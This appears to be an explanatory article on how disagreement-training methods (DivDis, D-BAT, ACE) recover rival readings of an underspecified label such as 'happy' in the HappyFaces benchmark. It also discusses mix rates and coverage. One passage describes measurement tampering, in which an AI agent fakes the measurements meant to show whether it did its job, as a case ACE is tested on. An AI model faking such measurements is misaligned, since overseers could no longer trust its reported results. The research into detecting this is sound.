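# Simplicity Bias and the Coverage Problem: How Many Rival Readings of a Label Like "Happy" Can Be Recovered

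## What it means for a label to have rival readings

People teach a computer a word such as "happy" mostly by showing it many cases, each marked as happy or not. Many different rules give the right answer on every example but disagree on cases unlike the examples, and ordinary training produces one of these rules without anyone choosing it. Since about 2022, several research groups have built methods that search for more than one rule, so that a person can compare the candidates and pick the one they meant.

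### Classifiers, features and shifts in the data

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a short list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets those values. Engineers collect examples that come with answers (the labelled data), compare the network's outputs with those answers, adjust the values slightly to reduce the errors, and repeat the last two steps many thousands of times. Nobody writes down what makes a face happy. The network ends up computing some rule, which the engineers know mainly through the answers it produces.

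A feature is a property of the input that a rule can depend on, such as the colour of the background, the curve of a mouth or a printed word. Training favours features that predict the label in the labelled data, whether or not they have anything to do with what the label means. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate this with an imaginary set of photographs in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A classifier could label every photograph correctly from either the animal or the background alone.

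Engineers normally test a classifier on labelled examples held back from training. That test can't distinguish the rival readings here, because the cows in the held-back examples stand on grass too. The difference shows only under a distribution shift, when the inputs come from a different mix of cases than the labelled data did and include, for example, a cow in the desert.

Real data have the same problem. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a thin tube called a chest drain. In one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a pneumothorax already had the drain in, so a standard classifier trained on those images can use the drain as its evidence for the disease. Lee and colleagues point out that such a classifier does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones it is meant to diagnose. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) mentions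 a case from CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which a program earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved it, the trained programs tended to ignore it and run to the right.

### The HappyFaces images

Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, built a set of images called HappyFaces that isolates the problem, and described it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labelled images, every smiling face carries HAPPY and every other face carries SAD. A second, unlabelled batch contains all four combinations, including smiling faces marked SAD and unsmiling faces marked HAPPY.

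The task is to produce two classifiers from this material, one that sorts by expression and one that sorts by word. The algorithm may use the unlabelled images, but it is given no information about which of the four combinations each belongs to. The classifiers are scored on further images, with equal numbers of each combination. If both sort by word, the one meant to sort by word is always right and the one meant to sort by expression is right half the time, for an average of 75%, so Aligned AI treats only performance above 75% as meaningful.

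The task's difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the expression conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because it leaves few conflicting images to learn from. The benchmark therefore records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the images right, along with the average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30%.

One commenter asked what would stop a contestant from cropping the pictures and training one classifier on the face at the top and the other on the text at the bottom. This is possible but counts as cheating, because the contestant would be supplying the knowledge of which features matter, and the task is to find those features. Another commenter objected that anyone buying a safety system would want that sort of knowledge built in, which seems right. Aligned AI replied that it meant HappyFaces as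 a toy model of monitoring, in which engineers who know their subject train the main system and the method helps them when features unexpectedly stop occurring together in use.

### Readings of a label

A reading is a rule that assigns the label to every possible input and fits all the labelled examples. Researchers also call it a hypothesis, extension, generalization or concept. The label "happy" in HappyFaces has at least two readings. A picture could count as happy because the face smiles or because the printed word is HAPPY. Both readings fit all the labelled images, but they disagree on a smiling face marked SAD.

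Which reading is correct depends on what the program is for. The printed-word reading is a failure in a program meant to recognise emotions, and Aligned AI considers it a serious safety risk in a powerful system. If the program is meant to extract text from images, the smile reading is the mistake. The intended reading is the one that the people who supplied the labels would endorse for new cases, so studying the labelled pictures alone will not reveal it.

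The label "happy" has more than two rival readings. If the people smiling in the labelled photographs felt good and the others did not, then a rule about felt pleasure, on which someone is happy to the extent that their experience feels good, fits the labels as well as a rule about smiles does. If the smiling people also had what they wanted and the others did not, then the labels also fit a rule about satisfied preferences, on which someone fares well to the extent that what they want is actually the case. Philosophers of welfare have long disputed whether pleasure or preference satisfaction is what matters. On a further reading, a picture is happy if the annotator, the person who labels it, would call it happy. This reading fits even mistaken labels, because the labels record what annotators answered.

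A smile and a printed word are surface features, which a classifier can read directly from its input. Felt pleasure is a fact about the person in the picture, and a classifier that receives only pixels can at best estimate it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, discussed a similar gap with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, in the episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He imagined an AI trained on videos of happy people. A goal defined on the videos themselves fits the training data perfectly, and Armstrong granted that it will always be the best fit. He thought a goal about actual people being happy would rank not far below it, because a system with a good model of the world should find that goal much more easily than a rule that ties the videos to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief but said he had not proved it.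 Even if he is right, his argument depends on the system already having a model of people, and a classifier trained only on HappyFaces has no such model.

### Complete correlation and underspecification

Two features are in complete correlation when they match perfectly in the labelled data, so the labels don't show which one matters. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, separate this from incomplete correlation, which earlier work had mostly studied. The correlation is incomplete in Waterbirds, a standard image collection, where the background usually matches the kind of bird but some water birds appear on land and some land birds on water. Engineers can make the network rely less on the background by giving these exceptions extra weight in training or repeating them many times, but HappyFaces has no such exceptions.

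Daniels and colleagues define the condition formally. They consider several human concepts, each a function from inputs to labels, one of which is the intended concept. The correlation between any two of them is exactly 1 in the labelled data but below 1 in the unlabelled data. More labelled data from the same source therefore cannot help identify the intended concept. For example, a million faces with matching words are no better than a thousand for deciding whether the label refers to the word or the smile.

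This situation is called underspecification, and both research groups cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for it. Lee and colleagues define it precisely using a set of near-perfect rules. If L(f) is the average error of a rule f on data like the labelled data, the ε-optimal set contains every available rule with L(f) ≤ ε, for some small ε. These rules give almost identical answers on such data, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them, yet ordinary training returns only one.

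The full set is too large to search, so Lee and colleagues use the unlabelled data to shrink it. They treat two rules as the same if they give the same answer on every unlabelled example. This lets them compare finite lists of answers instead of functions over all conceivable inputs. The approach is sensible, but it can merge different readings of a word like "happy". If everyone who smiles in the unlabelled photographs also feels good, and nobody else does, then smiling and felt pleasure count as one rule, even though they mean different things.

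### When features that went together come apart

Franklin and colleagues use the term model splintering for a change in the world that makes old definitions invalid. Their example is death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking around the next day. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons for the "deaths" they cause. Medicine has since moved to brain death, and a technique for repairing brains would require another revision.

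The remedy is concept extrapolation, which means carrying a concept into the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Daniels and colleagues use the term in a narrower technical sense, where the aim is to build a classifier that reproduces the intended concept on new data, using only labelled examples from the old data and unlabelled examples from the new.

According to Franklin and colleagues, almost any word can splinter, because human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features rather than anything more fundamental. Armstrong has used happiness as a main example. Happy people smile, tell surveys that they are happy, and tend to have friends and decent health, and certain brain chemicals accompany these features. Today the features occur together often enough for one word to cover them. But someone with paralysed facial muscles can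 be happy without smiling, and a program that prints "I am happy" forever has only one of the features. Armstrong thinks that some cases have no answer yet, such as whether a being without any continuing sense of identity could be happy. People will have to decide these cases, and until they do, there is no intended reading for a method to find.

Splintering sometimes leaves a concept with only one plausible successor. A car painted a new colour is still a car, and Armstrong told AXRP that the old concept of energy has a recognisable successor in relativity. But temperature, on his account, has two successors, which are the quantity physicists define from energy and entropy and the sensation of heat or cold.

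### What a person can choose from

Once a method has produced several readings, a single labelled example can be enough to choose among them. For the cows and camels, Lee and colleagues need a labelled picture of a cow in the desert. For HappyFaces, a smiling face marked SAD would do.

But a person can choose only among readings that have already been produced. Suppose a person uses "happy" to mean felt pleasure, and a method offers two readings, one based on the smile and one based on the printed word. When shown a smiling face marked SAD, the person answers "happy", which selects the smile reading. A photograph of an actor forcing a smile would expose the error, but the person is never asked about one because neither reading involves feelings.

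The number of readings a label should have is less obvious than it looks in HappyFaces. Armstrong told Filan that the number two there "is a human judgment of what features are important". He gave the example of a task with handwritten digits, in which a zero above another zero is labelled "zero" and a one above another one is labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, because every piece of every digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, predicts the label on its own. Which features are worth separating depends on the unlabelled images. The useful readings are the top digit and the bottom digit if those images show zeros above ones and ones above zeros, but other readings become useful if the images mix the left and right halves of digits.

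Nobody wants some of the possible readings. Filan gave the example of a man who wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, the currency's ever-growing public ledger, reaches a certain length, and a low balance from then on. All his behaviour so far fits this reading. Philosophers know such rules from "grue", an invented colour word that means green up to some date and blue afterwards. Armstrong would ignore them unless the evidence suggests a flip. He accepts that the space of possible extrapolations is huge and always growing, but says that the space of useful and acceptable ones is not.

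Coverage, the share of readings that a method recovers, can be calculated only once the set of possible readings is specified. A method that finds the smile and the printed word has recovered two out of two by the standard of HappyFaces. If the set also includes felt pleasure, satisfied preference and the annotator's opinion, the same method has recovered two out of five. The question is how many readings existing methods produce, and whether they are likely to include the one a person has in mind.

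## How disagreement training produces rival readings

Training the same network again from a different random start rarely gives a second reading. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained 32 copies of a classifier on collages of four small pictures, any one of which was enough to predict the label. Every copy relied on the same picture, a handwritten digit. On test collages where only one of the other three pictures predicted the label, the copies did no better than guessing. Simplicity bias is this tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label.

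Disagreement training gives the copies a reason to differ. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly a network is doing, and these methods add a term that grows when two classifiers are too alike:

loss = errors on the labelled data + weight × similarity between classifiers

The classifiers are often heads, which are small final stages attached to one shared network, but some methods train separate networks. Here, "head" refers to both kinds of classifier. The four methods below differ mainly in how they measure similarity, and that choice determines which unlabelled data they can use.

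### Separate gradients

Teney and colleagues compare heads by their input gradients. A head's gradient at an image is a list with one number for each input value, and each number gives the change in the head's score if that value rose slightly. For a head that sorts HappyFaces by word, the numbers are large on the pixels of the letters and close to zero on the mouth. The similarity of two heads g₁ and g₂ is

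δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

Here h is whatever the heads receive, either raw pixels or the output of a shared network. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient of the head's highest score, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is large when the same pixels push both scores the same way, and zero when the heads depend on separate pixels. The full loss is

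Σ R(gᵢ) + λ Σ δ(hₖ)

R(gᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled data. The second sum runs over every pair of heads and every labelled example hₖ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The method needs no unlabelled data, because it measures gradients only at the labelled examples. Near such an example, a head's score is roughly

g(h) ≈ g(hₖ) + (h − hₖ) · ∇g(hₖ)

All the heads fit the labels, so the first term is nearly the same for all of them. Their gradients differ, so their scores diverge as h moves away from the example.

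But different gradients don't guarantee different readings. In HappyFaces, one head could use the H of HAPPY and another the Y. Their gradients would hardly overlap, yet both would sort by word. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) suspected a similar problem when they tried the method with two heads on pairs of handwritten digits. The heads captured neither digit well when the penalty was strong, and gained almost nothing over ordinary training when it was weak. The researchers acknowledge that more heads might have helped, since Teney and colleagues used up to 96.

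The right number of heads is unclear. Teney and colleagues warn that if there are too few, one head may mix a feature the user wants with one they don't, and if there are too many, the wanted feature may be split across several heads. They don't guarantee that any of the heads will be good.

### DivDis: independent answers

The method of Lee and colleagues, called DivDis after "diversify and disambiguate", ignores how a head reaches its answers and compares only the answers, using the unlabelled data. Its heads share everything except the last layer of the network. The loss has three parts:

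Σ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_xent is the usual training loss, cross-entropy. For each labelled example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that head fᵢ gives to the correct label, so a confident right answer adds almost nothing to the loss. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other two parts count.

L_MI is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much the answer of one reveals about the answer of the other:

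L_MI = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of an answer a from one head and an answer b from the other. Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled examples that receive this combination, p(a) is the share that receive a from the first head, and p(b) is the share that receive b from the second. If the heads are statistically independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) · p(b), so every logarithm is zero and the penalty is zero. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. The published code uses natural logarithms, which only multiply every value by about 0.69.

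The method asks for independence between heads because they can disagree without using different features. Lee and colleagues point out that a head could disagree with another on every unlabelled example by giving the opposite answer. Both would then depend on the same feature, and the user would gain nothing. Mutual information is as high for perfect opposites as for perfect copies, so minimising it discourages both.

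L_reg discourages heads from giving the same answer to every image. A head that labels every unlabelled image "happy" is statistically independent of any other head, so L_MI alone would not penalize it. L_reg penalizes the difference between the head's overall share of each answer and a share p(y) that the engineer sets, usually copied from the labelled data. Performance does not depend much on the exact value of p(y).

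In a test on points in a plane, both heads first learned much the same rule. After about 100 training steps their rules began to differ, and they ended with different boundaries that both fitted the labels. Each step takes roughly twice as much computation as in ordinary training, because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one.

### D-BAT: a second head that contradicts the first

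Pagliardini and colleagues train their heads in turn, as separate networks. They call the method D-BAT, for diversity-by-disagreement training. The first head h₁ learns from the labelled data in the usual way and then stays fixed. The second head h₂ minimises its own error on the labelled data plus α times a penalty A, which for each unlabelled example is

A = −log [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

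The labels 0 and 1 could stand for "not happy" and "happy", in which case p₁(0) is the probability that the first head gives to "not happy". The bracket is the chance that the heads would differ if we sampled each one's answer from its own probabilities. When the heads are sure to differ, the bracket is 1 and the penalty is 0. As both heads' probabilities for the same label approach 1, the penalty grows without limit.

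Pagliardini and colleagues justify this loss with a worst-case argument. They assume that some rule fits both the labelled data and the unknown right answers on the unlabelled data. The first head can't be further from that rule than from the most different rule that still fits the labels, so the second head should be that most different rule. They also prove that the method works in a simple case with two features, colour and shape. If the first head uses only colour, and colour and shape conflict in every unlabelled example, the best second head uses only shape.

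They advise against training both heads at once because training was less stable that way and could leave out the simplest reading, which may be the right one.

The weight α has to be chosen carefully, and in the experiments it ranged from 1 down to one millionth. Large networks needed small values because they can easily disagree on the unlabelled data without using a new feature. Small values also worked better when the unlabelled data resembled the labelled data, because weighting disagreement heavily would then make the second head give plainly wrong answers.

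### ACE: disagreement on a few examples

The penalties in DivDis and D-BAT take in all the unlabelled data. ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, asks for disagreement only on the examples where the heads already differ most. (The name stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation.)

Two heads can disagree in two ways. The first can answer 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. For each unlabelled example, ACE computes the probability of each kind of disagreement, which for the first kind is p₁(0) · p₂(1). It ranks the examples by this probability and keeps the top k. It then does the same for the other kind. The loss on the unlabelled data is

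(1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(0) − log p₂(1) ] + (1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(1) − log p₂(0) ]

where the first sum runs over the top k examples for the first kind of disagreement and the second sum over the top k for the other kind. An engineer adds this, with a weight, to the usual loss on the labelled data. Lowering it makes the heads more confident in disagreements towards which they already lean. Examples outside the two lists cost nothing, so the heads are free to agree on them. ACE draws up the lists again for every batch, which allows a slight initial difference between the heads to grow into two separate readings.

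To set k, the engineer assumes a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the readings disagree. The value of k is half this bound times the number of examples. During training, the bound rises in steps from zero to the chosen value. If one kind of disagreement is much more common than the other, a variant ranks both kinds in a single list.

Another reason to want confident answers, according to Daniels and colleagues, is that confident heads tend to draw their boundaries through regions with few examples, between clusters of similar cases. If human concepts also have their boundaries there, ACE is less likely to produce a blended rule, such as one that depends half on the smile and half on the word. This assumption about human concepts rests on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that the world falls into categories which many different learners would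 find. The DivDis loss does not push heads towards confidence, and on realistic images its heads matched the two human concepts less well than ACE's did.

### The four combinations in HappyFaces

Suppose that the unlabelled data consist of 100 HappyFaces images, 25 of each combination of face and word, and that one head has learned to sort by smile and the other by word. The user hopes to find this pair of readings, so a good loss should not penalize it.

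The heads disagree on the 50 images in which word and smile conflict. The word does not predict the smile in this set, since half of the faces marked HAPPY smile and so do half of the faces marked SAD. The mutual information is therefore zero, and so is the DivDis penalty. D-BAT penalizes the heads for agreeing on the other 50 images. Those images look just like the labelled ones, so the penalty conflicts with the labelled data, which train the second head to answer "happy" on a smiling face marked HAPPY, while the penalty trains it to answer the opposite. When both heads are 99% confident, the penalty is about 3.9 for each image on which they agree and 0.02 for each image on which they disagree.

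Now suppose that the conflicting images are rare, with 45, 45, 5 and 5 images of the four combinations. The readings are the same, but the word now predicts the smile nine times out of ten. The mutual information of the correct pair is

0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

so DivDis penalises it. To reach zero while each head still answers "happy" half the time, the heads would have to disagree on 50 images. Only 10 show a conflict between smile and word, so the other 40 disagreements must come from images like those in the labelled data. Some heads that don't match either human concept can therefore score better than the heads the user wants.

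If the smile and the word conflict in every unlabelled image, D-BAT gives the correct pair of readings no penalty. DivDis gives the pair the maximum penalty of one bit, because the word is always the opposite of the smile and therefore predicts it perfectly.

| Mix rate | Information shared by the correct pair (DivDis) | Images on which D-BAT penalises the correct pair | Wrong entries in ACE's lists, bound 10% | Wrong entries in ACE's lists, bound 50% |
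|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0 of 100 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 |

A wrong entry is an image on which the correct readings agree but ACE trains for disagreement. With a bound of 10%, each of ACE's two lists holds five images, and every mix rate in the table provides at least five genuine conflicts for each list. With a bound of 50%, each list holds 25 images. At a mix rate of 10%, only five of those are genuine conflicts. The other 20 are wrong entries, because smile and word agree on them.

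Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two readings. The D-BAT penalty is lowest for the correct pair only at a mix rate of 100%. The DivDis penalty is lowest for the correct pair only when the mix rate equals the rate at which two independent readings would disagree. That rate is 50% if half the images are happy under each reading, and 32% (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) if 80% are. ACE gives the correct pair no penalty as long as, for each kind of disagreement, its assumed bound is no higher than the true rate.

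The bound has to be close to the true mix rate as well as below it, because leaving the correct pair of heads unpenalised is not enough. Ordinary training, with no disagreement term, never penalises that pair either. A low bound may leave many other pairs unpenalised too. With a bound of 10% and a true mix rate of 50%, for example, two heads can satisfy ACE on 100 images by disagreeing on 10 of the 50 conflicting images and agreeing on the rest.

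### Tests at different mix rates

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues first tested DivDis and D-BAT on points in a square. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the labelled data.) The labelled points fill two opposite quarters, so either a horizontal or a vertical line separates the two classes. The first head uses the horizontal line, but the intended reading is the vertical one.

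When all the unlabelled points lie in the other two quarters, the mix rate is 100%. D-BAT then finds the vertical line, while a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another finds a diagonal one. When the unlabelled points cover all four quarters evenly, the mix rate is 50%. DivDis then finds the vertical line, while D-BAT's second head becomes the exact opposite of the first and is wrong on every labelled point. Benoit and colleagues prove these results for heads whose predictions are completely confident, and find the same pattern in experiments with ordinary heads.

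The result also settles a dispute about mutual information as a measure of diversity. Pagliardini and colleagues had argued that it is "theoretically the wrong measure" because it leads to the diagonal on a task of this kind. Their unlabelled points all lay in the two conflicting quarters. They were right for those data, but their own loss, not mutual information, fails when the points cover all four quarters evenly.

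The same pattern appeared in images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. In the labelled data, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Benoit and colleagues varied the mix rate, which is how often the unlabelled data broke this pairing, and measured how well the best head recognised the vehicles. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from the best rate. Neither tuning the weight of the disagreement term nor adding heads restored the lost accuracy. As the mix rate approached zero, both methods fell to chance accuracy, which no method of this kind can avoid.

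D-BAT's performance depends on the mix rate between the intended reading and the one its first head learns. Benoit and colleagues showed this with a simple fully connected network and ResNet18, a standard image network. They built labelled data on which three rules agreed: the intended one, one that the simple network tends to learn and one that ResNet18 tends to learn. When the intended rule conflicted with the one the simple network tends to learn on every unlabelled image, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet18. When it conflicted with the one ResNet18 tends to learn instead, the figures were 55.4% and 77.0%. An engineer who doesn't know what the first head will learn can't know this mix rate in advance.

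Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with earlier methods and with ordinary training on six datasets, which did not include HappyFaces. Three were artificial: a grid of points, and two sets of images that joined handwritten digits to clothes or to vehicles. The other three were photographs of birds against land or water, photographs of celebrities in which hair colour matched gender, and pairs of sentences in which negation words such as "never" matched contradiction. For each dataset they set the mix rate to 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and ran every combination three times with two heads. They scored each method by its average accuracy on both readings, compared with ordinary training.

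ACE with a bound of 10% beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the theory predicts. D-BAT's typical result was low at every rate, probably because some datasets had two features of similar difficulty. Its first head then tends to learn a mixture of the two, and a second head that contradicts this mixture is also a mixture. These results fit the worked example. They support ACE as the better choice when someone has a fair idea of the mix rate, but not as the better choice in general.

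ACE also did well on the original Waterbirds images, where the correlation is incomplete. With a bound of 50%, it reached 92.8% accuracy on the birds and 90.7% on the backgrounds. DivDis was nearly as good on the birds, at 91.0%, but reached only 72.9% on the backgrounds. D-BAT reached 60.2% on the birds and 68.7% on the backgrounds.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) also relies on an incomplete correlation but takes a different approach. Kumar trains one network to convergence and then disturbs its inputs slightly. The network's predictions change far more often on labelled examples that break the correlation than on the rest, so these exceptions can be found without extra annotation. Giving them more weight raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 57.3% to 80.8%. The technique cannot help with HappyFaces, where the correlation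 is complete.

### Where ACE falls short

The bound is ACE's main weakness. Daniels and colleagues propose to estimate it by training with many bounds and watching the loss on held-back data. The loss should stay level while the bound is below the true mix rate and rise once the bound exceeds it. This method gave a very strong signal on the artificial images and a moderate one on the photographs. But they chose the cut-off for what counts as a rise knowing the true mix rates and the test results, and they describe the cut-off as somewhat ad hoc. The method also takes many training runs.

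The bound can sometimes come from knowledge of the task. Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on measurement tampering, in which an AI agent may fake the measurements meant to show whether it did its job. They set the bound at 10% because about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes, and they asked for only one kind of disagreement because tampering could only make a bad outcome look good. The best specialised method, which could compare several separate measurements that ACE did not use, did better than ACE on the two benchmarks tested. ACE came close to it on one and beat the simple baselines on the other.

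A second limit would remain even if the mix rate were known exactly. Heads can disagree because of features unrelated to the label, as long as they fit the labelled data. Suppose the unlabelled HappyFaces images were slightly darker than the labelled ones. One head could sort every image by its word, and another could do the same but reverse some of its answers for the darker images. They would disagree as much as the loss requires, and neither would use the smile. Pagliardini and colleagues report the same weakness in D-BAT, which fails when telling labelled from unlabelled data is easier than learning a new feature. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising heads for representing the two sets differently, but leave this to future work.

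### Choosing a head with a few labels

Someone still has to choose which head to use. Many of the accuracies above hold only if that choice is perfect, because Benoit and colleagues score whichever head best matches the test answers, and Daniels and colleagues use those answers to match heads to readings. Lee and colleagues test the choice itself.

The preferred procedure measures how far apart the heads' answers are on each unlabelled example, adding up the distances over all pairs of heads. A person labels the few examples with the largest totals, and the head that gets the most right is selected. On images of digits joined to vehicles, one label was enough, compared with about 32 when the examples were chosen at random. In tests on birds and celebrities with complete correlation, DivDis with four labels outperformed two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

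Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are sure to be enough. To pick the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it takes

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With one perfect smile head and one perfect word head, Δ is simply the mix rate, since the wrong head errs on exactly the conflicting images. For 95% certainty, the formula gives 36 labels at a mix rate of 50% and 877 at 10%. This is far too pessimistic for such clean heads, because one conflicting image settles the matter and 29 random images will include one with 95% probability. Even so, random labelling becomes expensive when conflicts are rare, and picking out the disagreements avoids most of that cost.

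The procedure depends on having more than one head. A common way to use fewer labels is to request them only for the examples on which a single classifier is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) uses a small artificial example to show why this fails after the classifier has learned a spurious feature. The classifier can be highly confident and wrong on the examples most worth labeling. For instance, a HappyFaces classifier that sorts by word will confidently label a smiling face marked SAD as sad.

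People can also choose between readings without any new labels. Programs such as Grad-CAM produce a heat map of the image regions that influence a classifier's answer. In the images of digits and vehicles, the map for one head covered the digit and the map for the other covered the vehicle, so a person who knew that the label was about vehicles could choose from a single labelled image. Heat maps would also distinguish a reading based on a mouth from one based on a printed word, but not two readings that depend on the same region, such as one that counts every smile and one that counts only sincere smiles.

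## How many readings fit the same labels

Two heads can recover at most two readings of a label. That can be all of them or almost none, depending on how one counts them.

### Coverage as a fraction

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage, the share of a stated set that a method finds, on puzzles where several explanations fit the same observations. The paper calls this share "recovery". In one puzzle, a program is given the top view of a grid and has to work out the height of the stack of blocks on each marked square. If there are two marked squares and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, 3 × 3 = 9 arrangements fit the view. If the program makes nine proposals that all fit, but only three are distinct, its recovery is 3/9, or 33%.

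Calculating the fraction requires a list of every explanation that fits, so Chen and colleagues chose puzzles small enough for a computer to produce one. It also requires a rule for when two explanations count as the same, which can be less obvious than it is with blocks. In a second puzzle, the program looks for a logical formula that predicts a trait in the offspring from the same trait in the two parents, x and y. The formulas "x" and "x or (x and y)" give the same prediction for every couple. The benchmark still counts them as two because it merges only formulas that differ by reordering, regrouping or repeating terms. Merging all formulas with the same predictions would be just as reasonable, but it would shorten the list and change every coverage figure.

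### Functions, answer patterns and concepts

A list of rival readings of a label such as "happy" could contain every function that fits the labels, every pattern of answers those functions give on the unlabelled examples, or only the rules a person would recognise as concepts.

Even for tiny pictures, too many functions fit the labels to list them all. A grid of nine pixels, each black or white, allows 2⁹ = 512 pictures. If 12 of them have labels, each of the other 500 could be happy or not, so 2⁵⁰⁰ functions fit, a number with 151 digits. When the inputs are measurements on a continuous scale, infinitely many functions fit, so any finite set of heads has zero coverage.

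Lee and colleagues make the number finite by grouping all functions that give the same answers on the unlabelled examples. With a yes/no label and n unlabelled examples, there are at most 2ⁿ groups, one for each pattern of answers. Benoit and colleagues make the same count (qⁿ if there are q possible labels) and point out that a flexible enough network can produce any of these patterns while fitting the labelled data. With a yes/no label, 100 images have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on one collection of tumour images with 600,030 unlabelled examples, for which the number of patterns has more than 180,000 digits.

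Lee and colleagues consider only near-perfect rules, which can vary little on unlabelled images that resemble the labelled ones, so the patterns differ mainly on the conflicting images. If smile and word conflict in 10 of 100 HappyFaces images, about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns remain, and if they conflict in 50, about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, remain. A higher mix rate makes the readings easier to tell apart but also greatly increases their number.

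The list of recognisable concepts is short, but its length is a choice. HappyFaces requires two readings, although two features are enough to allow four rules. The labelled images fix the answer for a smiling face marked HAPPY and an unsmiling face marked SAD, leaving open a smiling face marked SAD and an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. In those two open cases, a rule can follow the smile, follow the word, call both faces happy, or call neither happy. This last rule requires both a smile and the word HAPPY, which is sensible for a cautious user.

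| What counts as a reading | Readings that fit the labels | Coverage by one smile head and one word head |
|---|---|---|
| Any function, on continuous inputs | infinitely many | 0 |
| Any pattern of answers on 100 images | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | practically 0 |
| Any pattern on 10 conflicting images | 1,024 | 0.2% |
| Any rule based only on smile and word | 4 | 50% |
| Smile, word, felt pleasure, satisfied preference, annotator's opinion | 5 | 40% |
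| Smile, word | 2 | 100% |

The number of rules that fit the labels rises steeply with the number of features. A set of k yes/no features has 2ᵏ possible combinations, but if the features always agree in the labelled data, only two of these are labelled, all yes and all no. A rule can give either answer for each of the others, so 2 to the power (2ᵏ − 2) rules fit the labels, which is 64 for three features and 16,384 for four. For the four-picture collages of Teney and colleagues, only four of the 16,384 rules based on the pictures rely on a single picture.

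### When a longer list is no help

Since the labels don't show which of the fitting functions is correct, Lee and colleagues argue that a learner's beliefs should cover them "as comprehensively as possible". They compare this to the maximum entropy principle of spreading belief over every possibility the evidence allows.

Recovering literally every reading that fits the labels would defeat the purpose. A person chooses among readings by labelling a few examples, and in the worst case each yes/no label eliminates at most half of the candidates. If the candidates are all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns on 100 images, narrowing them to one takes 100 labels, so the person has to label every image by hand. Disagreement training saves work only because it leaves out nearly all the patterns.

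Restricting the kind of rule shortens the list far more than grouping does. In the test on points in a square, where the labelled points fill two opposite quarters, Benoit and colleagues allow only straight boundaries through the centre. As such a boundary turns from horizontal to vertical, it passes the unlabelled points in the other two quarters one by one, changing one answer each time. With 5,000 unlabelled points, this leaves at most 5,001 patterns instead of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, and 13 well-chosen labels are enough to find the right one.

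Lee and colleagues ran DivDis on points like these with 20 heads, each limited to a straight boundary. The heads spread over the whole range of lines that fit the labels, including the diagonal. Strictly speaking, 20 lines out of infinitely many is a coverage of zero. But if the heads were evenly spaced by angle, any line that fits would agree with the nearest head on at least about 96% of the points in the two disputed quarters, which is good enough for most purposes. One could therefore count a reading as recovered if some head classifies nearly all the points the same way.

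That definition works for straight lines because neighbouring lines give similar answers, but it doesn't make it practical to cover all patterns. Suppose a head counts as recovering every pattern it matches on at least 90 of 100 images. Each head then recovers about 1.9 × 10¹³ patterns, but covering all possible patterns would still take at least 6.5 × 10¹⁶ heads.

### Differences outside the unlabelled data

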